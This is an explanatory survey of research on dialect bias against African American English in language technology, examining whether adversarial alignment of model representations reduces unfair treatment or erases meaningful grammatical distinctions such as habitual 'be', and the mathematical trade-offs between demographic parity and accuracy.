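# Does adversarial alignment of model representations remove dialect bias or erase linguistic variation?

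## Dialect bias and what it means to align representations

Adversarial representation alignment trains a language model to represent text in a non-standard dialect and text in the standard variety similarly. Researchers developed it to remedy dialect bias, meaning worse accuracy, harsher judgement or other unequal treatment that stems from the variety a person writes in. But some differences between a dialect and the standard variety carry meaning, so a model that no longer distinguishes the two may treat speakers more evenly but lose some of the meaning of what they wrote. Most of the research concerns African American English (AAE), and its results may not hold for other varieties of English, let alone other languages.

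### Dialects and the standard

A dialect, or language variety, is a form of a language that people in a region or social group share, with its own regular grammar and vocabulary. In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) define African American English (AAE) as a grammatically patterned form of English used by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people.

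A reader who expects standard English can easily miss these patterns. In a recording on ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a website that documents the variety, a speaker says "He don't yell at you or nothing. He nice." AAE speakers can leave out "is" and "are" but not "am", so "I coming over" is ungrammatical in both AAE and standard English. The linguist Lisa Green's examples in *African American English/Predicative noun phrases*, "She a teacher" and "I'm happy", follow the same rule. The speaker in the ORAAL recording also says of children that "they be bothering you while you try and do your work". This "be" marks something that happens on and off over time. Standard English has no verb form for that and needs an adverb such as "always" or "all the time".

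Standard American English (SAE) is the variety that US schools, institutions and most training text favour, and it holds that position because of social status. In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, decided to take AAE into account when teaching SAE, and a public row followed. The *Linguistics Society of America (LSA) Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) describes AAE as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejects labels such as "slang" and "broken English". It also says that the distinction between a language and a dialect is mostly social and political. People call the varieties of Chinese dialects although their speakers cannot understand one another, and call Swedish and Norwegian separate languages although their speakers generally can. Correctness only makes sense within a variety. *African American Vernacular English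 Is Not Standard English with Mistakes* points out that a French speaker who writes "Londres" has not misspelled "London". Deas and colleagues prefer "White Mainstream English" to "Standard American English" to avoid implying that other varieties are "non-standard".

A dialect's status affects how often it appears in language models' training data, because the models learn from written text and prestige influences much of what people write down and publish. Deas and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.07% of the documents in C4, a large collection of web text used for training, reflect AAE, compared with 97.8% for the mainstream variety.

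### How toxicity detection exposed the bias

An early sign of dialect bias came from software that identifies the language of a text. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) ran a popular tool on tweets. It classed 13.2% of AAE-like tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of tweets whose wording they associated with white users. Nearly all of the rejected tweets that they checked by hand were in English. A company that discards "non-English" posts before surveying opinion would therefore lose a larger share of Black users' opinions than of white users' opinions.

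The problem became widely known through toxicity detection, the automatic flagging of hateful or abusive posts. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on each of two large sets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. The first classified 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive white-aligned tweets. The second wrongly classified 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets.

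Those error rates assume that the crowdworkers' labels are correct, which Sap and colleagues had reason to doubt. They asked new workers to judge 1,351 tweets under three conditions. Workers who saw only the text said an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time. That fell to 33.1% when the task also showed the tweet's dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked workers to consider the author's likely race. So some of the "toxicity" in the training data was annotators misreading a dialect. The experiment was small, three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid appearing prejudiced. Showing the dialect also didn't significantly change whether workers said they were offended themselves, although the prompt about race did.

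In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained simple word-based classifiers on five labelled datasets and ran them on tweets by users whose wording was predominantly AAE-like or predominantly white-aligned. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers put AAE-like tweets in a negative category significantly more often. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the AAE-like tweets offensive, against 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets.

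A higher flag rate is weaker evidence of bias than a higher error rate. Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in how often each group used words that the training data linked to abuse. Davidson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing only tweets that contained the same charged word. Most gaps shrank but persisted, so vocabulary accounted for part of the disparity and left much of it unexplained. A few gaps reversed. Among tweets with the "-a" form of the racial slur, one classifier flagged 57.8% of the AAE-like tweets as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones.

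Both papers are older and used small classifiers, so the 46.3% can't be assumed to hold for current systems. But they defined the problem that the first adversarial methods tried to solve. Dialect bias also includes lower accuracy on ordinary tasks and covert prejudice in language models' judgments of people based on how they write.

### What counts as fair

Accuracy alone reveals little about who is harmed by a classifier's errors. Sap and colleagues' first classifier agreed with the annotators on 94.3% of AAE tweets but only 87.5% of white-aligned ones, so it was more accurate on AAE tweets. This is probably because annotators had labeled most tweets in that dataset offensive, especially AAE tweets, so a classifier that flagged nearly all of them would nearly always agree with the annotators while wrongly flagging the inoffensive minority. Researchers therefore use several measures, each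 of which misses something.

| Measure | What it compares between groups | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | Share of all texts that get the correct label | Which errors fall on whom |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless texts that the classifier flags | Abuse that the classifier misses |
| Miss rate | Share of harmful texts that the classifier lets through | Harmless speech that it silences |
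| Demographic parity | Share of all texts that get a given label | Whether the labels are right |

Equality of opportunity requires that those who deserve the good outcome get it equally often in each group. In moderation, this means that harmless tweets from each group stay up equally often, so false positive rates are equal.

These measures can conflict. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 AAE tweets are abusive and 100 of 1,000 other tweets are. A perfect classifier flags 5% of the AAE tweets and 10% of the others, which violates demographic parity. A classifier that flags nothing satisfies demographic parity and has a false positive rate of zero in both groups, but it protects nobody from abuse. Something close to this happens in practice. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages and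 found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated when evaluators report only false positives. They compared languages, but the arithmetic is the same for dialects.

The choice also depends on how far one trusts the labels. Every measure in the table except demographic parity requires knowing which texts are truly harmful. If the labels come from prejudiced annotators, a classifier can score well on all of these measures by copying their prejudice. Demographic parity doesn't require labels, but it assumes that the groups post harmful text equally often. Sap and colleagues state this assumption when they compare flag rates on unlabelled tweets.

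### Representations, adapters and adversaries

A language model converts each word or sentence into a representation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called a vector, and computes its output from that. Texts with similar vectors tend to get similar outputs. If "He nice" and "He is nice" have very different vectors, a classifier trained only on standard English may misclassify the first. Representation alignment is training that makes the vectors of such sentences more similar. It is distinct from "alignment" in the sense of giving AI human values.

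To achieve this, developers can retrain the whole model or insert adapters, which are small trainable modules placed between the model's existing layers while all the other weights stay fixed. *TADA* (Held, Ziems and Yang, 2023) used adapters with about 895,000 trainable weights, while retraining the full model would adjust 110 million. Training fewer weights matters for dialects because text to train on is scarce.

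There are two ways to make vectors alike. The direct way uses parallel pairs, texts with the same intended meaning in the dialect and in the standard, and penalises the distance between the two vectors in each pair. The adversarial way trains a second network, called the adversary or critic, to identify which representations came from dialect text. The main model is then trained to make the critic fail. The critic trains again on the altered representations, and the two steps repeat until the critic can do no better than chance.

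Training a critic requires only two sets of text, each labeled with its dialect, which makes the method practical. But the critic compares the sets as wholes, so adversarial training alone doesn't keep a sentence's representation close to that of its translation. Developers have to add a second objective for that, such as accuracy on a task or the distance between parallel pairs. The critic may also fail to detect dialect only because it is weak, so researchers afterwards train a separate classifier, called a probe, to check whether dialect is still detectable.

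### Three goals that are easy to confuse

Papers on this subject often speak of "removing dialect bias" when they mean quite different things.

*Erasure* aims to remove dialect from the model's representations so that no probe can recover it. Such methods are generally called concept erasure. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) uses an adversary with a similar aim, to reduce the influence of dialect on a hate speech classifier, though it measures success by the false positive rate on AAE.

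*Conversion* moves dialect text towards its standard counterpart. Held and colleagues keep the representations of SAE sentences fixed and train the adapter to move the representations of dialect sentences towards them.

*Invariance of answers* requires only that the model respond in the same way to the same content, however it represents that content internally. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) argue in *Multi-VALUE* that inclusive language technology must be "dialect invariant", which they define as constant performance across dialects. This is a looser condition than identical answers, because a model can get 80% of questions right in both varieties but miss different questions in each.

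Any of these can occur without the others. A bilingual reader knows whether a question is in French or English and gives the same answer either way, which is invariance without erasure. The main model could also defeat the critic by giving "He nice" the representation that "He is late" used to have. The two sets of representations would then be identical overall, so no probe could detect the dialect, but the model would give the wrong answer. Conversion can shorten the distance between every pair and still leave a small, consistent offset that a probe detects easily. So evidence that a method reached one goal is not evidence that it reached another, and the complaint that alignment "erases" a dialect applies most strongly to methods that pursue erasure or conversion.

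### Where the data come from

Two resources stand behind much of the evidence, and both shape what "dialect" means in the experiments.

To build TwitterAAE, Blodgett and colleagues started with 59.2 million geolocated US tweets from 2013 and looked up the racial make-up of the neighbourhood, typically 600 to 3,000 people, from which each was sent. They then used a statistical model to link words to demographic groups and estimate how much of each tweet's wording came from each group. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can therefore get a low AAE score if its words are more strongly associated with other groups. The method does find AAE, since the "be" construction from the ORAAL example was about twelve times as common in the African American-aligned part of the corpus as in the white-aligned part.

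However, no one asked the Twitter users how they speak or who they are, and Blodgett and colleagues call the census figures "a rough proxy". They kept only casual conversation, removing retweets, tweets with links, and tweets from users with 1,000 or more followers. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) notes that Twitter's early users skewed young. Studies that keep only users with consistently high scores, as Davidson and colleagues did, may also exclude people who switch between AAE and SAE.

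A more serious worry for adversarial training is that the labels come from individual words. They reflect online abbreviations and spellings as well as grammar, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that some words that signal race in this model also signal abuse in the toxicity datasets. A critic trained on these labels will cause the main model to discard whatever predicts them, which may include slang, topic and profanity. The critic may also miss an AAE sentence whose only distinctive feature is its grammar.

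Multi-VALUE is a program that works in the opposite direction, rewriting standard sentences by grammatical rules. It has 189 rules across 50 dialects of English, drawn from a database that professional linguists compiled. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two AAE rules together turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". The program applies a rule every time if the feature is obligatory in the dialect, 60% of the time if it is moderately common and 30% if it is rare. Researchers can use it to make a parallel pair from any sentence with almost no effort. Its forerunner, described in *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022), covered 11 features of AAE, and fluent speakers checked each one.

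Dialect speakers also checked the larger program, and by majority vote, all 92 rules with enough examples to assess were at least 81% accurate. But the speakers recruited across ten dialects included 29 of Chicano English and only one of urban AAE. The program leaves out vocabulary by design, and it also misses the shifts of topic and tone found in real dialect writing. Held and colleagues acknowledge that their own training data lacks these shifts too.

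It is unsettled whether rule-made text makes models look better or worse than they are. For Indian English, Ziems and colleagues found that Multi-VALUE slightly exaggerated the drop in performance. One model scored 70.8 on the rule-made questions and 72.3 on versions that native speakers had corrected. They made no such corrected set for AAE, but Pan and colleagues cite later research in which human-written AAE hurt accuracy more than Multi-VALUE's imitation did. Results on rule-made AAE may well therefore overstate how well models handle the dialect. A newer benchmark, *EnDive* (2025), has the language model GPT-4o write the dialect versions from three examples per dialect, so the text is limited by what the model has learned about the dialect instead of by fixed rules.

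Multi-VALUE also has a deeper limitation that more rules would not fix. It creates every sentence by transforming a standard one, using rules its developers designed to preserve meaning. The results are therefore unlikely to include meanings that AAE can express more compactly than SAE, and a method that erased those meanings could still get a perfect score.

### Four questions for any method

1. Does accuracy on dialect text rise? A result on sentences that speakers wrote themselves counts for more than one on rule-made sentences.
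2. Does the gap between groups shrink? If it does, one should check which side moved, since a gap also closes when the model gets worse at the standard.
3. Does the model keep distinctions of meaning? "They be bothering you" describes a habit and "They bothering you" something going on now, and a model that maps both to "They are bothering you" has lost information that the speaker supplied.
4. Can the model still write in the dialect when a user asks for it? A classifier never has to, but a chatbot might, and accuracy scores on multiple-choice questions will not reveal the loss.

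## Linguistic evidence: what dialects express that the standard does not

A model can ignore some differences between AAE and SAE without losing anything, but others change what a sentence means. The clearest examples of these are the words AAE speakers put before a verb to mark aspect, which is whether an event is still going on, is over or keeps happening. Tense, by contrast, places the event in the past, present or future. Green's *African American English* (2002) describes three of these words in detail: "be", stressed "BIN" and unstressed "done". All three look like standard auxiliary verbs, so people who don't speak AAE may give them the standard meaning.

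| AAE sentence | Meaning | Nearest word-for-word SAE | What the SAE version loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bruce be running" | Bruce usually runs, or is usually running | "Bruce is running" | The repetition |
| "She BIN running" | She has been running for a long time | "She has been running" | The long time |
| "I BIN called her" | I called her a long time ago | "I have called her" | The long time |
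| "I done pushed it" | I have already pushed it | "I have pushed it" | Very little |

### Habitual "be"

AAE speakers can drop "is", but dropping habitual "be" changes the meaning. "Bruce running" normally means that he is running now or these days. The difference remains even when the sentence names a time. "Bruce running when I leave for work" means that he is already running at that point, while "Bruce be running when I leave for work" means that he is usually already running then, or that he usually sets off then.

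The standard simple present, "Bruce runs", is closer but still not equivalent. Green points out in *-ing as an Agreement Marker in African American English* (2007) that "Bruce work on old Thunderbirds" can be true of someone who knows how to repair the cars but has never had the chance. "Bruce be working on old Thunderbirds" is true only if he actually does it from time to time. D'Jaris Coles, a researcher quoted in a UMass article on AAE, imagines a well-behaved boy, Billy, who gets into a single scuffle after being provoked. One could say that Billy fights, "but he don't be fighting".

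How children understand "be" gives some evidence that this distinction is part of the grammar. Janice Jackson showed children a picture of Cookie Monster sick in bed without cookies while Elmo ate some, and asked, "Who be eating cookies?" Cookie Monster is the right answer if "be" is habitual. On similar tasks, Green and Roeper (2007), in *The Acquisition Path for Aspect*, found that AAE-speaking children scored significantly higher than children who spoke another vernacular, whose scores were no better than chance. The AAE speakers were still learning, though. In Green's tests, 25 young AAE speakers gave 48% to 60% correct answers on each of four habitual "be" questions.

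### Stressed "BIN" and completive "done"

Only stress distinguishes "BIN" from "been". "She been running" means that she has been running, and "She BIN running" adds that she has been doing so for a long time. How long depends on the activity, and Green notes that it could be fifteen minutes or fifteen years. "She BIN running" can also mean that she started running long ago and still runs now and then, whereas "She BIN ran" means that she finished long ago.

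Reading a dialect sentence as standard English can reverse its meaning. "She BIN married" means that she is married and has been for a long time, but "She has been married" suggests that the marriage is over. Kuha (2000), in *AAVE stressed BEEN interpretation*, quotes a survey question by the linguist John Rickford in which "She BIN married" is the reply to someone asking whether a woman is married. When Kuha's students answered the question as homework, 14 of 40 said she was not married now, although Kuha had just taught them what "BIN" means. This was a class exercise at one university and 37 of the students were white, so it does not show how common the misreading is.

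Ordinary spelling doesn't mark stress, so a model that reads text may have to work out from context which "been" the writer meant. Stressed "BIN" is also rare. *Range in the Use and Realization of BIN in African American English* (Green, Yu and colleagues, 2022) found only 20 instances in the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a large public collection of interviews. An alignment method could therefore erase "BIN" with hardly any effect on average accuracy.

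In AAE, "done" marks an event as over. Green overheard a train passenger say "I done pushed it" after being told to push her seat. The standard "I have pushed it" means nearly the same thing, but the two forms aren't always interchangeable. "His sister has known that for five years" is fine in SAE, but "His sister done knew that for five years" sounds odd in AAE because knowing has no natural end.

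Removing "be" can change the meaning more when it is combined with "done". One of Green's speakers says that when the television news comes on, "we be done read it in the newspaper", meaning that they have usually read it by then. Another says, "I make any kind of move, this boy be done shot me", warning that the boy will shoot if the speaker moves. Without "be", the last part becomes "this boy done shot me", which means that the boy has already shot the speaker.

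### When two sentences become one

Suppose a manager reads a message about an employee. "She late" normally means that she is late now. "She be late" means that she is often late, whether or not she is late today. The table compares both with the standard "She is late" and omits the less common reading of "She late" as "She is late these days".

| Situation | "She late" | "She be late" | "She is late" |
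|---|---|---|---|
| Often late, and late today | True | True | True |
| Often late, but on time today | False | True | False |
| Rarely late, but late today | True | False | True |
| Rarely late, and on time today | False | False | False |

"She is late" accurately translates "She late", which describes the present. It can mistranslate "She be late", which describes a habit, because someone can be late today without usually being late, or usually be late but be on time today. If alignment gives all three sentences the same representation, the model must respond identically to them. Suppose a manager asks it to sort messages into "absent this morning" and "attendance problem", and half the messages are "She late" and half are "She be late". The model will sort only half of them correctly. Later training can't recover the difference if the model has only these words to go on. A longer message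 might help. "She be late every Monday" still conveys a habit without "be", because of "every Monday".

Merging "She late" with "She's late" is harmless by the same test, since AAE speakers use both and the two are true in the same situations. The same holds for many differences in spelling and pronunciation. For example, one text in the dataset of Deas and colleagues has "dats" where the standard version has "that's", and the spelling doesn't affect whether the sentence is true.

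Most dialect variants may well be replaceable with standard forms without losing meaning. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026), a linguist marked five grammatical features in 500 turns of CORAAL conversation. The linguist found a missing "is" or "are" in 32 turns, "is" or "was" with a plural subject in 31, a missing "-s" on the verb in 17, habitual "be" in 14 and multiple negation in 12. Only habitual "be" adds a distinction that the usual standard equivalent lacks, and it accounts for 13% of the combined count. The linguist did not count "BIN" or "done", so the true share of meaning-bearing features would be somewhat higher.

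### Literal and social meaning

The examples so far concern literal meaning, but the choice of a variety also has social meaning. It can convey who the speaker is, how they feel about the subject and how close they are to the listener. Deas and colleagues cite earlier research by Grieser in which African Americans discussing race-related issues used AAE grammar to draw attention to race without mentioning it. A standard paraphrase could preserve every fact in such a remark but lose this emphasis on race.

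Vocabulary can carry social meaning too. *Spoken Soul* (Rickford and Rickford, 2000) describes sociologist Teresa Labov's study of 89 slang terms, in which race was the best social predictor of which terms young people knew. Black students at mostly white colleges still knew the Black terms, which suggests that these words connect people across social classes. The same words can also be friendly in one group and hostile in another. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance et al., 2025) gives the example of "You're a fool", which white listeners may take as an insult but which is often banter among African Americans. The n-word is the most charged case, because some speakers use it as a friendly in-group term and others as a slur.

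Literal and social meaning can overlap. In AAE, "a" followed by the in-group form of the n-word can mean "I". Deleting the word as offensive may therefore obscure who did what.

Tasks differ in how much they depend on literal and social meaning. To solve an arithmetic problem written in AAE, a model needs only the literal content. A medical assistant needs that too, including aspect, because "my chest be hurting" describes a recurring symptom and "my chest hurting" a current one. Detecting abuse or emotion depends heavily on social meaning, and a chatbot that replies to people needs both kinds. Sorting messages by topic may need little of either.

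### What happens when listeners and machines misread these features

Professional listeners make these errors too. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested 27 Philadelphia court reporters, about a third of the city's official pool, on 83 recorded AAE sentences. The reporters were certified as 95% accurate, but they transcribed 59.5% of the sentences correctly and could paraphrase only about a third. In 31% of cases, their errors changed who did what, when, or where. One reporter heard "he don't be in that neighborhood" and wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood", which changes a statement about what he doesn't usually do into a plan. Another wrote "He got home" for a first-person sentence containing the n-word that meant "I got home a long time ago". Both accent and grammar contributed to these errors, but some reporters transcribed every word of a sentence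 correctly and still paraphrased it wrongly.

Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, isolated the effect of grammar more cleanly. Using recordings of Black speakers from CORAAL, they compared 376 instances of habitual "be" with 2,974 other uses of "be". Google's speech recogniser got 71.6% of the other uses right but only 32.7% of the habitual ones. DeepSpeech, an open-source system, got 39.2% of the other uses right and 8.0% of the habitual ones. The gap persisted when Martin and Tang controlled for background noise, speaking speed and differences between speakers, so accent alone can't explain it.

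They suspect that the systems learned likely word sequences from text that contained little AAE. A system could then transcribe "I be in my office by 7:30" as "I'll be in my office by 7:30". Results for longer recordings fit that explanation. When Google's system processed a speaker's whole turn instead of one utterance, its accuracy rose to 76.9% on ordinary "be" and fell to 28.5% on habitual "be". The errors also spread to nearby words. In single utterances, the error rate for words before "be" was 55% for habitual "be" and 37% for ordinary "be".

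Those systems are now old, and recent language models can at least spot the feature when asked. De Timmerman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini a definition and an example of each of the five features and asked whether it occurred in short conversations. Both models found every conversation with habitual "be", but there were few such conversations, and the models also reported features that weren't there. When they ran without step-by-step reasoning, more than three quarters of their reports of a missing "-s" were wrong. Spotting a "be" is also easier than working out whether the person is late today. Still, these models evidently encode the difference between habitual and ordinary "be", which alignment could erase.

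Emotion recognition depends more on social meaning. Dorn and colleagues collected 2.7 million tweets posted in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014, and had annotators label the emotions in 875 of them. About half of the 875 had many AAE features, and for those the researchers used only the labels of three African American annotators fluent in AAE. Measured against these in-group labels, the better-performing models falsely detected anger more than twice as often in AAE tweets as in the others. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, did so in 60% of the AAE tweets and 25% of the others. GPT-4o mini's false anger rate was 2.8 times as high on AAE tweets, and it missed joy in them four times as often. Latimer, a version of the same model further trained on oral histories and community publications, did only slightly better on anger, at 2.6 times.

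The in-group annotators reported more anger than the other annotators did, and anger was the emotion on which they agreed most, so they don't seem to have been reluctant to see it. The main weakness is that three people can't represent all AAE speakers, and a single person labelled about a quarter of the AAE tweets.

The study also can't show that grammar caused the errors, because Dorn and colleagues' measure of AAE includes slang, the n-word and expressions such as "I divorced his ass", in which "his ass" means "him". The labels from models and out-group annotators followed these profanity-based features more closely than the in-group labels did. The models therefore seem to have made much the same mistake as the out-group annotators, treating strong language as a sign of strong hostility.

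Removing dialect information might reduce such errors if a model had learned to associate AAE itself with anger. It could also make them worse, because the swear word would still be in the text but the model would have lost a clue to how the writer meant it.

### Does a faithful paraphrase solve the problem?

Defenders of alignment can reply that most AAE sentences have a faithful standard paraphrase, so a careful method need not lose much. The evidence largely supports them on literal meaning. Green gives a standard equivalent for nearly every example in her book. Deas and colleagues had four native AAE speakers rewrite a sample of AAE texts in mainstream English and discarded the texts that had no counterpart. They kept 346 of what appear to have been 372 texts, so about 7% were discarded. A method that matches "She be late" with "She is usually late" preserves the distinction between habitual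 and current lateness, because SAE also separates "She is usually late" from "She is late".

The outcome then depends on the quality of the pairs. A translation that replaces habitual "be" with an adverb has to put the adverb in the right place. Harrison, Martin and colleagues (2022), for example, use "usually" in "I am usually in my office by 7:30". But translating "Some of them be big and some of them be small", a remark about bicycles that Green discusses, as "Some of them are usually big" would suggest that bicycles change size, so Green writes that it is usually the case that some of them are big. Bare "be" is also not always habitual. "You be surprised how the Lord can use you" means "You'll be surprised", and a rule that always inserted "usually" would get it wrong. A paraphrase of "BIN" has to convey the long time involved and make clear whether the situation continues, and a paraphrase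 of "be done" may need an "if".

Pairs generated by rules don't reliably meet these requirements. In Multi-VALUE's pair "She is always studying" and "She always be studying", both sentences contain "always", so a model can match them while ignoring "be". It may then treat "She be studying" as "She is studying". Adversarial training without pairs offers even less protection against this error.

Even better pairs can't preserve all of the social meaning, because a standard paraphrase leaves out the speaker's choice to use AAE. Deas and colleagues had annotators rate separately whether a rewrite kept the meaning and whether it kept the tone. Losing the tone doesn't matter for an arithmetic problem, but a moderation system may need it to tell banter from an insult.

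## Theory: what identical representations guarantee and what they cost

Some effects of alignment are mathematical and hold for any model or dialect. If representations of AAE text and other text have exactly the same distribution, every classifier built on them satisfies demographic parity: it flags texts from both groups at the same rate. If one group's texts are labeled toxic more often than the other's, such a classifier must also disagree with some of the labels. Whether that is a loss depends on whether those labels were correct.

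### Why equal flag rates follow

Two groups have the same distribution of representations when each possible representation is equally common in both. For example, a simple model might have only three representations and give the first to 50% of each group's texts, the second to 30% and the third to 20%. A classifier that uses only the representation must treat all texts with the same representation alike. If it flags the third, it flags 20% of each group, and if it flags the second and third, it flags 50% of each. Any such classifier flags both groups at the same rate, even if someone designed it to discriminate.

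If a classifier flagged AAE more often than other text, its flags would reveal the dialect. Suppose it flagged 30% of AAE texts and 20% of the others. A critic that predicted "AAE" for every flagged text and "other" for the rest would be right 55% of the time on an equal mix. So if no critic can beat 50%, no such classifier exists, and if the best possible critic reaches 55%, flag rates can differ by at most 10 points. But Zhao and Gordon (2019) note in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that a real critic has limited capacity, so adversarial training achieves parity only approximately.

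The guarantee also requires that the classifier receive only the aligned representation. If the model also passes the original words to the classifier, bypassing the aligned layer, the argument no longer applies.

Parity holds only between the groups that the critic compared. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, for example, counts a tweet as AAE if a word-based model gives it at least an 80% probability of being AAE. Perfect alignment would then equalise flag rates between high-scoring and low-scoring tweets, but not necessarily between people who speak AAE and people who don't.

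### The cost when label rates differ

A group's base rate is the share of its texts labeled toxic. Zhao and Gordon proved that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates on the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates.

To prove this, let p be the base rate for AAE, q the lower base rate for other text, and f the share of texts that the classifier flags. Parity makes f the same for both groups.

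1. The labels mark a share p of AAE texts as toxic, but the classifier flags only f of them. It therefore misses at least p − f.
2. The classifier flags a share f of the other texts, but only q of them carry the label. It therefore wrongly flags at least f − q.
3. Adding the two gives (p − f) + (f − q) = p − q. The flag rate cancels out, so no choice of f avoids the cost.

In one test set, 71% of the tweets classed as AAE carry a toxic label. Suppose that 30% of other tweets do. If a classifier flags both groups at the same rate, its error rates on the two groups sum to at least 41 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 20.5% or more. A classifier that flags 71% of both groups can match every AAE label, but it wrongly flags at least 41% of the other tweets. One that flags 30% of both can match every label on the other tweets, but it wrongly leaves at least 41% of AAE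 tweets unflagged. At a rate of 50%, the minimum errors are 21% for AAE tweets and 20% for the others.

When a developer labels only standard text and aligns unlabeled dialect text to it, the errors will tend to fall on dialect speakers. If the classifier is perfect on standard text, all 41 points of error fall on AAE. For this reason, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when label rates differ.

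Overall accuracy can hide this because the theorem adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) describes a dataset in which only 6,205 of 134,457 tweets count as AAE. Annotators labelled 94% of the AAE tweets and 36% of the SAE tweets toxic. A classifier that flagged 36% of each group could match every SAE label while contradicting the labels on 58% of AAE tweets. If it also matched the labels on all the remaining tweets, its overall error rate would be under 3%.

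Partial alignment lowers the minimum total error. In the 71% and 30% example, if flag rates may differ by 10 points, the two error rates must sum to at least 31 points. If flag rates may differ by 41 points, the minimum is zero, because a classifier that matches every label produces that gap.

Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on US census data, predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 19.7 points. They trained the same network with different weights on the adversary.

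| Weight on the adversary | Gap in positive predictions (points) | Sum of the two error rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 28.6 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 29.5 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 36.0 |

Closing most of the gap added two points of error, and gaining the last 0.4 points of parity added another 6.5. The errors already summed to 27.5 points before any alignment, above the theorem's minimum of 19.7, so the theorem alone did not require them to rise. That minimum is a poor predictor of how much error a given method will add. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) tries to address this by working out which combinations of accuracy and invariance any representation could reach, which lets researchers check how much of a method's loss of accuracy was avoidable.

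### When the cost is a correction

So far, an error has meant any disagreement between the classifier and a label. But annotators sometimes label harmless AAE as toxic, and disagreeing with those labels is an improvement.

Suppose that of 100 AAE tweets, 30 are truly toxic, 41 are harmless but labelled toxic, and 29 are harmless and labelled correctly. Of 100 other tweets, 30 are toxic and all the labels are correct. A classifier that flags exactly the toxic tweets in both groups satisfies parity and makes no real mistakes, but its measured error rate on AAE is 41% because it disagrees with the 41 wrong labels. If 50 of the AAE tweets were truly toxic and the labels stayed the same, parity would still limit the classifier to 30 flags. The measured error rate would again be 41%, but only 21 points would come from wrong labels, and the other 20 would be toxic tweets the classifier missed.

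Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to be fair?* that, generally, a trade-off measured on biased data is itself biased. *ABCFair* (2024) tested methods on a school performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. As the methods became fairer, their accuracy fell on the biased labels and rose on the unbiased ones. This is good evidence that the effect occurs in practice, though the data did not involve dialect.

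Parity fixes how many tweets a classifier flags, however, and not which ones. The table shows three classifiers on the 100 AAE tweets.

| What the classifier flags | Number flagged | Errors against the labels | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 truly toxic tweets | 30 | 41 | 0 |
| 30 of the 41 mislabelled tweets | 30 | 41 | 60 |
| Every tweet labelled toxic | 71 | 0 | 41 |

A developer who has only the labels cannot tell the first two classifiers apart, because both satisfy parity and have the same measured error. But the second flags 30 harmless tweets and lets all 30 toxic ones through, which is worse than copying the annotators. Favier and colleagues warn that rebalancing can lead further from a fair result unless it changes the right labels.

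Whether training finds the first classifier or the second depends on how the mislabelling happened. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) assumes that it happens at random among the disadvantaged group's members who deserve the good outcome. In moderation, that would mean annotators mislabel harmless AAE tweets regardless of their wording. The harmless AAE tweets that keep their correct label are then a random sample of all harmless AAE tweets. Equality of opportunity, which here requires that tweets labelled harmless stay up equally often in both groups, can therefore let training find the classifier that is best on the true labels. Blum and Stangl prove that this works for any amount of mislabelling below 100% if the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the data and the best possible classifier errs on fewer than a third of cases.

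They call demographic parity inadequate for the same job. Suppose that half of each group's posts are harmless, but the dataset is missing half of the harmless AAE posts. Then only a third of the AAE posts in the data are harmless, so the truly best classifier leaves up a third of the AAE posts and half of the other posts, which violates parity. Such gaps are plausible in toxicity data because the way researchers sample abusive posts can skew which topics and authors they collect.

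Their verdict can be too harsh if no posts are missing. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive the exact conditions under which demographic parity succeeds in a similar setting. If mislabelling is the only flaw in the data, success depends on the group's share of the data multiplied by the share of its harmless posts that annotators mislabel. If the best possible classifier makes no errors, this product must be below one half, which it always is when AAE is a minority of the dataset. The limit falls as that classifier's error rate rises. At an error rate of one third, the limit is one quarter, so demographic parity would fail in a dataset that was 40% AAE and whose annotators mislabelled 70% of the harmless AAE posts, where the product is 0.28.

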